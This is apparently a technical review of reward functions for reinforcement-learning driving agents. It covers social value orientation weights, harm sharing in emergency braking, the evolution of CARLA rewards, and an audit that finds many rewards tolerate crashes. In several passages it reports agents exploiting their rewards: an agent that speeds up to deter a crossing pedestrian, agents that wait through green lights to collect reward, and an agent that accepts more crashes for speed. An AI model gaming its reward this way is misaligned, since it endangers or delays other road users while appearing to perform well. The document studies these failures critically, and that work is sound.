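Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, put one pedestrian beside a straight 60 m road and trained agents at five social value orientation angles from 0° to 80°. The car's own reward includes 40 for reaching its goal, −100 for a collision and a term that encourages it to finish quickly. The pedestrian's part of the reward increases with their walking speed toward the other side, provided they cross in front of the car. It shrinks toward zero as the car gets close, because a car that stops right beside someone may frighten them.

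In the episodes Crosato and colleagues plot, the agent at 0° accelerates to stop the pedestrian from crossing, while at 40° and 80° it yields. They point out that standard reinforcement learning produces the 0° agent when the reward covers only the car's goals.

Accelerating works because of how the pedestrian is modelled. The pedestrian has a willingness to cross between 0 and 1 and stops trying to cross when it falls to 0.3 or below. Willingness rises with the time the pedestrian would have to spare and falls when the car accelerates. For a pedestrian who needs 1.5 s to clear the lane of a car 20 m away, willingness moves toward 0.66 if the car holds 8 m/s, but toward 0.15 if the car is doing 10 m/s and accelerating as hard as it can. The agent gets a clear road without coming near a collision, so a study that counts only collisions would record the trip as perfectly safe.

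A large weight on the pedestrian did not guarantee polite driving either. When Crosato and colleagues trained their agents with this pedestrian from the start, all of them became aggressive, even at angles close to 90°. The pedestrian was so cautious that the agents rarely discovered the reward for yielding. The researchers solved this by using a reckless pedestrian who always crossed for the first half of training. The agents learned to brake, and those with larger angles then found that braking for the cautious pedestrian increased their reward.

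In the formula, the collision penalty is part of the car's own reward, so it shrinks as the angle increases. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 100 at 0° but only 17 at 80°, so an agent that puts more weight on the pedestrian gets a smaller direct penalty for running them over. Crosato and colleagues state that changing the angle did not affect pedestrian safety, but nothing in the formula ensures this. Poots avoided the problem by keeping the crash penalty at −20 for every angle.

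### Sharing out the harm in an emergency stop

Sometimes a car can protect itself only by putting another car at risk. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) studied three heavy vehicles in a line, 5 to 10 m apart and traveling at 18 to 22 m/s. The first brakes as hard as it can. The agent controls the second, which receives the warning after 0.5 s, and the third starts braking at 0.8 s. If the second brakes fully, it may avoid hitting the first but be hit by the third.

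When vehicles with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ collide at a speed difference of $\Delta v$, Wang and colleagues define the harm to the first vehicle as

$$H_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,\Delta v^2$$

and the harm to the second as the same expression with $m_1$ on top. The heavier vehicle suffers less, but the two always add up to $\Delta v^2$. The agent's reward penalizes collisions on both sides according to $\Delta v^2$, along with short TTCs, short distances and jerk. There is a bonus if nobody collides.

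The experiment compared four methods in 10,000 random emergencies. One was full braking, which the paper calls "non-ethical". Another used a formula to find the constant deceleration that would cause the least total harm. The other two were hybrids that compared this formula with a learned policy and used whichever had the lower predicted harm. One learned policy used PPO, and the other used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its actions during training.

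| Method for the middle vehicle | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

An average harm of 33.6 is equivalent to one collision at a speed difference of 5.8 m/s, and 5.6 to one at 2.4 m/s. The drop from 33.6 to 5.6 is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of selfish training, because the full-braking baseline is a fixed rule and nobody trained an agent to protect only the middle vehicle. Most of the improvement also came without any learning. The constant-deceleration formula cut harm by 71%, and the hybrids raised that to 83%.

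Some of these collisions were unavoidable. For example, when the gaps are 7 m and the first and third vehicles are both travelling at 20 m/s, the third needs about 49 m to stop but has only about 47 m, even if the middle vehicle ends up touching the first.

In a separate test of 5,000 emergencies, a partly trained PPO policy collided less often than the constant-deceleration formula (74.7% against 85.3%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9).

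Total harm also leaves out how the harm is divided among road users. Wang and colleagues trained a PPO agent and a SAC agent on the same reward, and the two hybrids had almost the same average harm. In one example, though, the PPO agent first accelerated toward the vehicle in front and kept more distance from the one behind, while the SAC agent braked most of the time and kept more distance from the one in front. The choice of algorithm would probably matter to anyone in the front vehicle.

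### Who sets the weight, and what others supposedly want

In all of these studies, the researchers chose both the weight on others and the definition of what is good for them.

| Reward | Whose outcomes count | What the designers assumed they want | How the designers set the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poots | The cars ahead and behind in the highway lane | A large gap, a centered merge and no slower car in front | Compared three angles |
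| Toghi and colleagues | Nearby autonomous and human-driven cars | Speed, and a successful merge | Minimized crashes and failed merges |
| Crosato and colleagues | One pedestrian | To cross quickly in front of the car, with some distance from it | Compared five angles |
| Wang and colleagues | All three vehicles | Low impact speeds | Weights not printed |

How selfless a given angle makes the agent depends on the units of the two utilities. Doubling every weight in the others' utility changes their relative importance as much as raising φ from 45° to 63°. Poots describes π/4 as weighting all parties evenly, yet in his formulas, driving one meter per second slower than the car behind lowers the reward eight times as much as one meter per second of the agent's own speed raises it.

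The total weight on other road users can also depend on how many there are. In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues add up the outcomes of every other vehicle the agent can observe. At 45° (π/4), each of those vehicles counts as much as the agent itself, so ten together count ten times as much. The same angle therefore weights other drivers quite differently in that study than in RACE-SM.

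Choosing the angle that sets the weight on surrounding cars by its results still requires deciding which results count. In their study of coordination, Toghi and colleagues picked the angle with the lowest combined rate of crashes and failed merges, counting the two equally. But a failed merge ends in a crash in their simulation, and the two rates were 12.8% and 12.2% when all four cars were altruistic, so they measured nearly the same thing. The choice did not take into account delays to the drivers behind.

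None of the four rewards is based on asking road users what bothers them. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from how people behave. According to Crosato and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2018) used it to build a courteous driving model for merging. Crosato and colleagues decided against the method because it needs a lot of data. It might also miss some of what matters to other drivers. Someone who brakes to let a car in may be happy to help or may have had no choice, and the braking can look the same in a recording.

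## City driving in CARLA and what its rewards counted from 2017 to 2026

Poots, Toghi and the others who used social value orientation had to decide what other road users want. Designers who train agents in CARLA, the city-driving simulator, have mostly avoided that decision by using rewards that count other road users only when the agent hits them. Many agents have learned to drive in CARLA since 2017, so their rewards can be compared by how much they penalize a crash and whether they penalize a close call.

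### The 2017 reward and the price of a crash

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced the simulator and trained an agent to drive to a destination among cars and pedestrians. With distances converted to meters, its reward at each step was

$$r_t = \Delta\left[d + \frac{v}{20} - \frac{c}{50{,}000} - 2\,(s + o)\right]$$

Here Δ is the change since the previous step, $d$ is the progress toward the goal, $v$ is the speed in km/h, and $c$ is the damage from all collisions so far. The variables $s$ and $o$ are the shares of the car's footprint on the sidewalk and in the opposite lane.

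Because every reward term measures a change, the agent can regain most of what it loses in penalties. It loses 2 when it drives fully onto the sidewalk and gains 2 when it drives off again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s step, which Knox and colleagues give as the first author's best guess, ten seconds on the sidewalk lower its return by about 1.3, the equivalent of 1.3 m of progress. The same is true of driving on the wrong side of the road. Likewise, the agent loses 1.5 when it brakes from 30 km/h to let somebody cross and regains it when it speeds up, so yielding lowers its return little apart from the delay.

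Collision damage never decreases, so the agent cannot recover that penalty, but its size is unclear. Knox and colleagues give damage a range of 0 to 1. If that is right, wrecking the car reduces the reward by 0.00002, equivalent to 0.02 mm of progress. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe damage as accumulated impact but give no unit or range. CARLA's *Measurements* documentation for a later version defines it as accumulated impulse in kg·m/s, with no upper limit. In those units, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 30 km/h and stops adds 12,500, for a penalty of 0.25, equivalent to 25 cm of progress.

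Even this may be wrong for the 2017 agent, because CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018) introduced the metric units after the paper appeared. If the older version used centimeters instead of meters to measure impulse, the penalty for the same crash would cancel the reward for as much as 25 m of progress. The 0.02 mm figure is therefore one possible reading, and probably not the most likely one.

An impulse measure would also penalize hitting a person lightly. A 75 kg pedestrian struck at 30 km/h adds only about 600 kg·m/s, so the penalty is roughly a twentieth of that for hitting the wall.

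Ending the training episode after a collision probably discouraged crashes more than the damage term did, because the agent lost any reward it would have earned by driving on. Steady driving at 30 km/h earned 0.83 a step, or about 83 in total at the same discount factor. But this agent never drove well enough to have that much reward to lose.

### What the 2017 agent hit

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the agent with a pipeline of hand-written driving rules and with a network that imitated recorded driving. The table gives the average distance each drove between infractions in a town with traffic, under the conditions used for training.

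| Infraction | Hand-written rules | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the opposite lane | 10.2 km | 33.4 km | 0.18 km |
| Driving on the sidewalk | 18.3 km | 12.9 km | 0.75 km |
| Hitting a fixed object | 10.0 km | 5.38 km | 0.42 km |
| Hitting another car | 16.4 km | 3.26 km | 0.58 km |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 18.9 km | 6.35 km | 17.8 km |

The learned agent hit other cars 28 times as often as the rule-based agent did. It reached its destination in only 7% of these trials, compared with 77% for the rule-based agent and 83% for the agent trained by imitation. Even on empty streets, it succeeded in only 14% of trials. Because it usually failed to find its way even without traffic, its behavior is weak evidence of what its reward encourages. The refundable penalties may have contributed to its wandering across lanes and sidewalks, but a lack of driving skill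 would have contributed too.

Surprisingly, the reinforcement learning agent hit pedestrians less often than either rival in new weather, in a new town and in both together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a large penalty for hitting pedestrians explains this, but their reward formula has no separate term for pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians also try to avoid cars, which helps all three systems.

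The collision counts are also small. The imitation network drove about 57 km in the new-weather tests, so its average of 11.2 km per pedestrian collision is based on around five collisions.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe in their introduction a driver who must brake for a pedestrian while another car comes up fast from behind. This agent's reward reflects the effect on the driver behind only if the cars collide, and the same is true of the infraction table.

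### Paying for contact and little else

Knox and colleagues describe the rewards of several later CARLA agents. *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combined imitation with reinforcement learning and gave its agent a reward equal to its speed in km/h at every 0.1 s step, up to a limit. *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) used a speed reward that peaked at 5 m/s and subtracted 0.1 per step to discourage dawdling. *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2020) used rules to work out a desired speed from traffic lights and obstacles, then rewarded the agent for matching it.

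| Reward | Penalty for a collision | Progress that earns it back | Cost of a close call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 100 for a car or pedestrian, 50 for anything else | 2.8 m (car or pedestrian) | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 1 m at 5 m/s | None |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 1 | 0.8 m at 30 km/h | Some, if the agent approaches an obstacle too fast |

These penalties look very small, and Knox and colleagues' audit examines the crash rates they would allow. But a collision also ends the episode, as it did for the 2017 agent, so the agent loses the reward it would have earned afterward. At a steady 60 km/h and CIRL's discount factor of 0.9, that future reward is worth about 600, six times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. For Toromanoff and colleagues' agent, the ratio is about 100 to 1. A close call does not reduce this future reward.

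CIRL penalizes a second in the opposite lane or on the sidewalk ten times as heavily as hitting a person. The agent loses 100 points for hitting a person and 100 for every step in which it overlaps either the lane or the sidewalk, which adds up to 1,000 per second.

Under Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, an agent driving at 30 km/h when the rules call for a stop receives 0.25 per step for speed instead of 1. The agent therefore loses reward for a dangerous approach before it hits anything. This applies to the obstacles the rules take into account, and nothing in the description suggests that a car behind the agent affects the desired speed.

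One CARLA reward from the same period does fall when the agent is close to other cars. According to Knox and colleagues, the agent in *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) earns 0.02 for each meter of lengthwise distance to the closest vehicle, up to 20 m, and 0.1 for each meter of sideways distance. It earns 0.75 per planning step when no vehicle is nearby and 0.2 when the closest car is 10 m away in the same lane, measured between the cars' centers.

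At ten planning steps a second, the loss is 5.5 per second, and nine seconds of it equal the penalty for a collision. The closest vehicle may well be the one behind, so this reward can penalize a cut-in. It also penalizes the agent for waiting in an ordinary queue, where it doesn't inconvenience anyone.

A later design instead penalized early crashes less. In *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the collision penalty is half the reward the agent has earned so far in the episode, up to a maximum of 20. The agent earns reward for distance along the route, so a crash in the first few meters brings almost no penalty. This presumably keeps an agent early in training from learning that staying still is safest, but it makes the penalty for hitting somebody depend on how far the agent has already driven.

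### Waiting at a green light

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Toromanoff and colleagues' design became the dominant one for CARLA agents. Roach (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) rewards the agent for matching a desired speed, position and heading computed by hand-written rules. Think2Drive (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses the same general design but trains inside a learned model of the simulator.

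When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, the agent sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so an agent that waits through the green soon earns that reward again. In many training runs the agent eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights, apparently to catch the next red.

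Anyone behind such a car would also miss the light, though Jaeger and colleagues did not measure that delay. This nuisance came from rewarding the agent for looking like a well-behaved driver, which counts against the idea that agents become a nuisance mainly through being rewarded for progress.

### What the leaderboard score records

CARLA has a public leaderboard, and Jaeger and colleagues used its scoring on a benchmark called longest6 v2. This has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with between 5 and 21 staged dangerous situations, and the other cars drive at up to 80 km/h. The main result is the Driving Score:

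$$\text{Driving Score} = \text{route completion (\%)} \times \text{penalty factor}$$

The penalty factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. In a rough calculation, Jaeger and colleagues multiply it by 0.65, the median value, for each infraction. A finished route with two infractions then scores 42, while an agent that stops halfway with no infractions scores 50, if stopping brings no penalty of its own.

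The score falls quickly on long routes. Think2Drive's published results include an average success rate of 84% per situation and an overall score of 56.8. Jaeger and colleagues estimated that an agent with that success rate would commit about 14 infractions over 90 consecutive situations and score 0.6, so they doubt that the published score comes from the unmodified long routes.

The infractions they report for their own tests are collisions with pedestrians, collisions with vehicles, and driving too slowly. They do not report braking by other drivers. The score stays the same if the agent pulls out and the car behind stops 10 cm short, or if the agent follows another car at a distance of one meter. CARLA does blame the agent when a car hits it from behind, which gives the agent some reason not to cut in too closely, but such collisions are rare in traffic that reacts quickly.

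The minimum-speed infraction may even push the agent toward less considerate driving. Waiting for a comfortable gap slows the car down, and the score penalizes slow driving but not pulling out and making someone else brake.

Jaeger and colleagues also tested CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Its score includes TTC and comfort along with progress and speeding, and drops to zero after certain violations, such as a collision. A close call therefore lowers the score even without a collision. The main results list collisions and route completion separately but not TTC, so they don't show how CaRL did on it.

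### Rewarding only the completed route

CaRL is Jaeger and colleagues' own agent, and its reward is deliberately plain:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_t$ equals 1 unless the agent violates a soft rule, such as the speed limit or a bound on comfort. A violation reduces the progress reward for as long as it lasts. A major infraction ends the episode, and the agent also loses $T = 1$ if it collided or ran a red light.

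An agent can receive at most 100 on a route, however fast it drives, and arriving early increases its return only through discounting. A speed reward gives the agent a little extra for taking almost any gap that lets it go faster, but this reward removes most of that incentive. The penalty for a crash equals the reward for 1% of the route, or 10 to 20 m on routes like those in the test, but an agent that crashes halfway also loses the reward for the remaining 50%.

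The table compares CaRL with retrained versions of Roach and Think2Drive, with the rule-based PDM-Lite, and with PlanT, which learned by imitating PDM-Lite. Lower infraction figures are better.

| Method | Driving Score | Route completed | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Minimum-speed infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 73 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 7.67 |
| PlanT | 62 | 96% | 0.07 | 0.43 | 3.18 |
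| Think2Drive | 7 | 39% | 0.97 | 2.55 | 18.05 |
| Roach | 22 | 77% | 0.45 | 2.42 | 7.12 |
| CaRL | 64 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.71 |

CaRL had about 15% as many vehicle collisions as Roach and almost never hit a pedestrian. The rule-based driver hit half as many vehicles as CaRL, but it averaged 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4 km/h and had advance information about which dangerous situation was coming.

The reward accounts for only part of CaRL's lead over Roach. Better training settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 34. CaRL's reward, with the batch size that suited it, reached 38 on a similar amount of data. The jump to 64 came from using thirty times as much data. The reward did matter indirectly, because Roach's reward collapsed to a score of 2 with larger batches, which Jaeger and colleagues needed in order to scale up. (They ran all these comparisons themselves, and they had to rebuild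 Think2Drive from its description because its code is not public.)

One of CaRL's two main failures is that cars sometimes hit the agent from behind when another car runs a red light. The agent may have braked to avoid one collision and caused another, but the results show only the contact.

CaRL's comfort rule concerns how the agent's own car moves. Jaeger and colleagues had no human data for CARLA's vehicles, so they set wide limits and warn that the ride might be uncomfortable in a real car.

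The nuPlan results provide a rare test of whether an agent relies on other drivers to brake for it. In one version of the test, the other cars replay their recorded movements and cannot react to the agent. In the other, they follow IDM and can react. CaRL, retrained for nuPlan, had a collision score of 97.4 among the replayed cars and 97.1 among the reactive ones, where higher is better. If the agent had relied on making others brake, it should have scored clearly lower among the replayed cars.

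This is reassuring but limited, because the recorded cars were moving around a human driver whose place the agent takes. They therefore often leave room for an agent that drives similarly. Each scene also lasts only 15 s.

### A penalty that grows with risk

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, object that designers have long treated safety only as a penalty for collisions. If an obstacle blocks the road, a person would wait, but an agent that loses reward for every moment of waiting may eventually earn more reward by driving into the obstacle. The researchers want the reward to respond to the risky actions before a crash.

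The new paper acknowledges that a few earlier rewards penalized near misses, short times to collision or short headways. In CARLA, Kamran and colleagues penalized risk at intersections with blocked views in 2020. The new paper adds a single graded penalty that covers several kinds of encounter and carries the same weight as progress.

For two cars in the same lane, the penalty depends on the gap $g$ between them and a desired gap $r$:

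$$P = \left[\left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

It is 1 when the cars touch, about 0.06 at the desired gap and practically zero beyond that. The full formula adds a similar term for the sideways gap. (As printed, it would give almost no penalty for two cars exactly in line, because their sideways gap is negative and squaring makes it count as distance. Presumably the code treats negative gaps as zero.)

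The agent computes $P$ twice, with half the weight on each result. The geometric version uses a fixed $r$ of 2 m. The dynamic version uses the gap the agent would need in a bad case, in which the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² while the agent accelerates at 6 m/s² for a reaction time of 0.3 s and then brakes at only 4 m/s²:

$$r = 0.3\,v + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6\cdot 0.3^2 + \frac{(v + 6\cdot 0.3)^2}{2\cdot 4} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\cdot 8}$$

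The agent's desired speed in the experiment is 4 m/s, at which it earns 0.67 per step for progress. When both cars drive at that speed, $r$ is 4.7 m.

| Gap | Headway | Risk penalty per step | Progress reward minus risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.25 s | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| 2 m | 0.5 s | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 3 m | 0.75 s | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 5 m | 1.25 s | 0.02 | 0.65 |

A penalty based only on time to collision (TTC) would miss all of this tailgating. Unlike a collision penalty, a penalty for following too closely lowers the agent's total reward when it follows at 1 m, even if the car ahead never brakes.

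For vehicles on crossing paths, Abouelazm and colleagues replace the dynamic version with a logarithmic TTC penalty that starts at 7 s and reaches its maximum at 0.7 s. After weighting, the penalty is 0.27 per step at a TTC of 2 s, while standing still incurs a penalty of 0.125 per step because the agent is below its desired speed. Ignoring discounting and the other risk terms, the agent should be willing to wait about two seconds to avoid one second at a TTC of 2 s. With only a collision penalty, it would have no reason to wait unless it expected to crash.

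Abouelazm and colleagues ran the experiment at intersections without traffic lights in one CARLA town. They trained one agent with a reward based on progress and traffic rules, a second with added terms for driving style and comfort, and a third with those terms and the risk penalty. They tested all three at intersections the agents had not seen. Each cell lists the agents in that order.

| Traffic density | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Off the road (%) | Average speed (m/s) |
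|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34.2 / 64.0 / 73.1 | 42.5 / 35.5 / 19.6 | 23.2 / 0.2 / 7.3 | 2.75 / 3.26 / 3.47 |
| 0.75 | 26.6 / 45.5 / 60.6 | 55.6 / 53.9 / 30.5 | 17.7 / 0.1 / 8.9 | 2.59 / 3.13 / 3.11 |
| 1.0 | 21.2 / 36.3 / 48.4 | 61.9 / 62.7 / 38.8 | 16.7 / 0.0 / 12.8 | 2.42 / 2.91 / 2.78 |

Style and comfort terms almost eliminated driving off the road but did little to reduce collisions in the two denser settings. The risk penalty then cut the collision rate by an average of 21 percentage points, which matches the 21% in the paper's abstract. Relative to the previous rate, the reduction is about 42%.

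In the densest traffic, collisions fell by 24 points, but off-road driving rose by 13. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary tradeoff between keeping a safe distance and finishing the drive. The tradeoff is strange because the agent loses 50 for leaving the road, as much as for a collision at full speed and more than for any slower one. On a real street, a car that swerves off the road to avoid another car may hit a pedestrian.

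The penalty didn't make the agent freeze. None of its trials timed out, even though the reward didn't penalize timeouts.

These results cover only contact and progress. The paper argues that near misses matter but reports no times to collision, headways or braking by other cars, so it isn't known whether the drivers who were not hit had an easier time. The collision figures also combine vehicles with static obstacles. Even the best agent crashed in 20 to 39% of trials at walking or jogging speed, so collisions were still a much bigger problem than a lack of courtesy.

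Abouelazm and colleagues calculate the desired lengthwise gap for a car ahead, an oncoming car and a fixed obstacle, but not for a car behind the agent. If the agent turns into a road at 4 m/s and ends up 4 m ahead of a car doing 6 m/s, the geometric penalty at that distance is practically zero. If the dynamic formula applied with the roles reversed, the car behind would need a gap of 8.7 m and the agent would lose 0.42 per step.

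Yan and colleagues' 2026 highway agent, which also drives in CARLA, closes this gap because its safe distance also applies to the car behind.

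## An audit of published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 audit by Knox and colleagues that appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, examines the rewards of 19 publications for design errors, including five of the CARLA rewards compared above. Knox and colleagues included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and added some from venues devoted to driving. They tried to reconstruct the whole task for ten of the papers. This usually meant writing to the authors, because only the CIRL paper fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

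### The eight checks

Most of the checks need only the reward function and a description of the task, so a designer can run them before training anything.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
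| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 failed |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Agents pick up a bad habit that the reward encourages | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
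| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent performed well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 failed |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that a reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. The check for missing attributes is the most relevant to other road users, but it is one of the last four, and Knox and colleagues did not count how many rewards fail it. They examined crashes much more thoroughly.

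### A crash halfway or a parked car

For the preference-order check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that any sensible group of people would choose the parked car. Then they estimated the total undiscounted reward for each.

This report has not yet discussed two of the rewards in the table. The reward in *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) is for a car that drives slowly through crowds, and the one in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues, 2018) is for a car in a racing video game.

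| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Liang and colleagues (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Min and colleagues | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| *Learning Hierarchical Behavior* | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
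| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher return than the parked car. The tenth paper, *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2019), uses a simulation in which crashes appear to be impossible. The racing reward is a special case because it is for a video game, where crashes injure no one.

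In most of the seven, the agent earns reward throughout the drive and is penalized for the crash only once. CIRL's agent earns 600 per second at 60 km/h and loses 1,100 in the crash, including the penalty for a second in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route, but this agent would gain more than it lost on any route longer than about 61 m. The doubt about the units of damage in the original CARLA reward doesn't change its result either. Even if hitting a wall at 60 km/h canceled 50 m of progress, the drive with the crash would still earn about 450.

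A completed drive scores highest under all nine rewards, so none of these agents would earn more by crashing than by arriving. The check shows only that a policy certain to crash halfway would score higher than one that never sets off.

The result can depend on what happens after a crash. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.75 for each collision, and can keep driving afterward. An agent that hits one car and then reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than the 0 it gets for staying parked. If a collision ended the drive, the agent would score −0.75, and the reward would pass. Without discounting, driving and staying parked score the same at one and a third collisions per completed trip.

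*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behavior agrees with a person's. It warns that the score may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe. For driving, the designer's choice of whom to ask also matters, since a passenger and the driver behind may rank the same cut-in differently.

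### How many crashes a reward accepts

Isele and colleagues' reward and the one in LeTS-Drive pass the preference-order check, so Knox and colleagues asked how often an agent could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Let $p$ be the share of drives that succeed. The indifference point is the value of $p$ at which

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

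In their example, the crash returns −10, the parked car −5 and the completed drive 10. Then −5 = 10$p$ − 10(1 − $p$), which gives $p$ = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. On a 1 km route, the car covers a third of a kilometer in successful drives for each crash, plus the half kilometer before the crash itself:

$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.75} + 0.5\right) \times 1\ \text{km} = 0.83\ \text{km per collision}$$

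For Isele and colleagues' reward, they assumed a turn of about 20 m that takes 4 s. Completing it earns 1 and loses 0.2 for the time, for a return of 0.8. Crashing halfway returns −10.1, and waiting at the line until the 20 s limit returns −1. So

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.8349, \qquad \left(\frac{0.8349}{0.1651} + 0.5\right) \times 0.02\ \text{km} = 0.11\ \text{km per collision}$$

An agent could therefore crash in 16.5% of its crossings and still score as well as one that never left the line. Isele and colleagues used a 60 s limit when the view was blocked. With that limit, the penalty for waiting is 3, so by the same calculation the agent could crash in about 35% of crossings.

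LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision, or a crash in 3.8% of its 40 m drives. (The appendix prints a crash return of −515.71, which seems to leave out the penalty for speed. The published result follows from −2,342, the value in the table.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues multiplied the rate of police-reported crashes among Americans aged 16 and 17 by 37 to estimate how often a legally drunk driver of that age crashes. The result is roughly one crash per 2,000 km. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that, and LeTS-Drive's allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer. The comparison is rough, because police reports miss minor bumps and a kilometer at walking pace through a crowd differs greatly from a kilometer of ordinary road, but those differences would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 2,000.

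Isele and colleagues' reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, to set a standard as strict as the drunk teenager's crash rate.

### Whether a heavier penalty would leave the car parked

Because the agent crashes constantly at the start of training, a penalty that large may teach it, correctly, that it isn't good enough to drive. It then stays still and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

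Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a better policy or adjust the penalty during training. The true reward should reflect the risk tolerance people want on a real road. Designers can begin training with a lighter collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves.

They add that a small fixed crash penalty loses its effect as driving improves. With a penalty of 10, an agent that crashes in half its crossings loses an average of 5 per crossing. An agent that crashes once in a thousand crossings loses an average of 0.01, as much as Isele and colleagues' agent loses by waiting 0.2 s. Halving that lower crash rate would raise the average reward only as much as waiting about 0.1 s less.

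The audit did not test this schedule on an agent, and left it to future work to show that agents can learn from stricter rewards. Evidence from other studies is mixed. One way to give an agent a better starting policy is to start training in light traffic, which got Bouton and colleagues' merging agent off the ramp. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), simulated pedestrians reached their goals reliably with a collision penalty of around 0.05 and did worse with much higher or lower penalties, so a heavy penalty can hurt learning, at least for simulated pedestrians. The merging agents in *Act to Reason* (2021) also got stuck on the ramp for a while, until random exploration got them moving again.

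Some reward functions include a term meant to keep the car from standing still. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 0.1 at every step for this purpose, and 200 for a collision. The speed term probably matters more than the per-step penalty, since the agent earns 8 per step at its desired speed of 8 m/s, which offsets a collision penalty in 25 steps.

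Other rewards rank their objectives. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) puts collisions and leaving the road first, followed by the risk of a near miss, lane keeping, progress and comfort. In their 2025 paper on risk, Abouelazm and colleagues kept progress near the top because an agent may learn never to move if progress has the lowest weight.

### From the reward to the driving

The audit evaluates reward functions and doesn't measure how trained agents drive. Under Isele and colleagues' reward, driving scores higher than not driving as long as fewer than 16.5% of crossings end in a crash, but their agents crashed in at most 1.4% when they had a clear view. The crash rate can fall well below the break-even point because an agent that can drive still raises its return by avoiding crashes. Lowering the crash risk by one percentage point raises the return by 0.109, as much as waiting 2.2 s less.

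A lenient reward can still do harm later in training. Rachum and colleagues trained a highway agent with such a reward, and as training went on it began to accept more crashes in order to drive faster.

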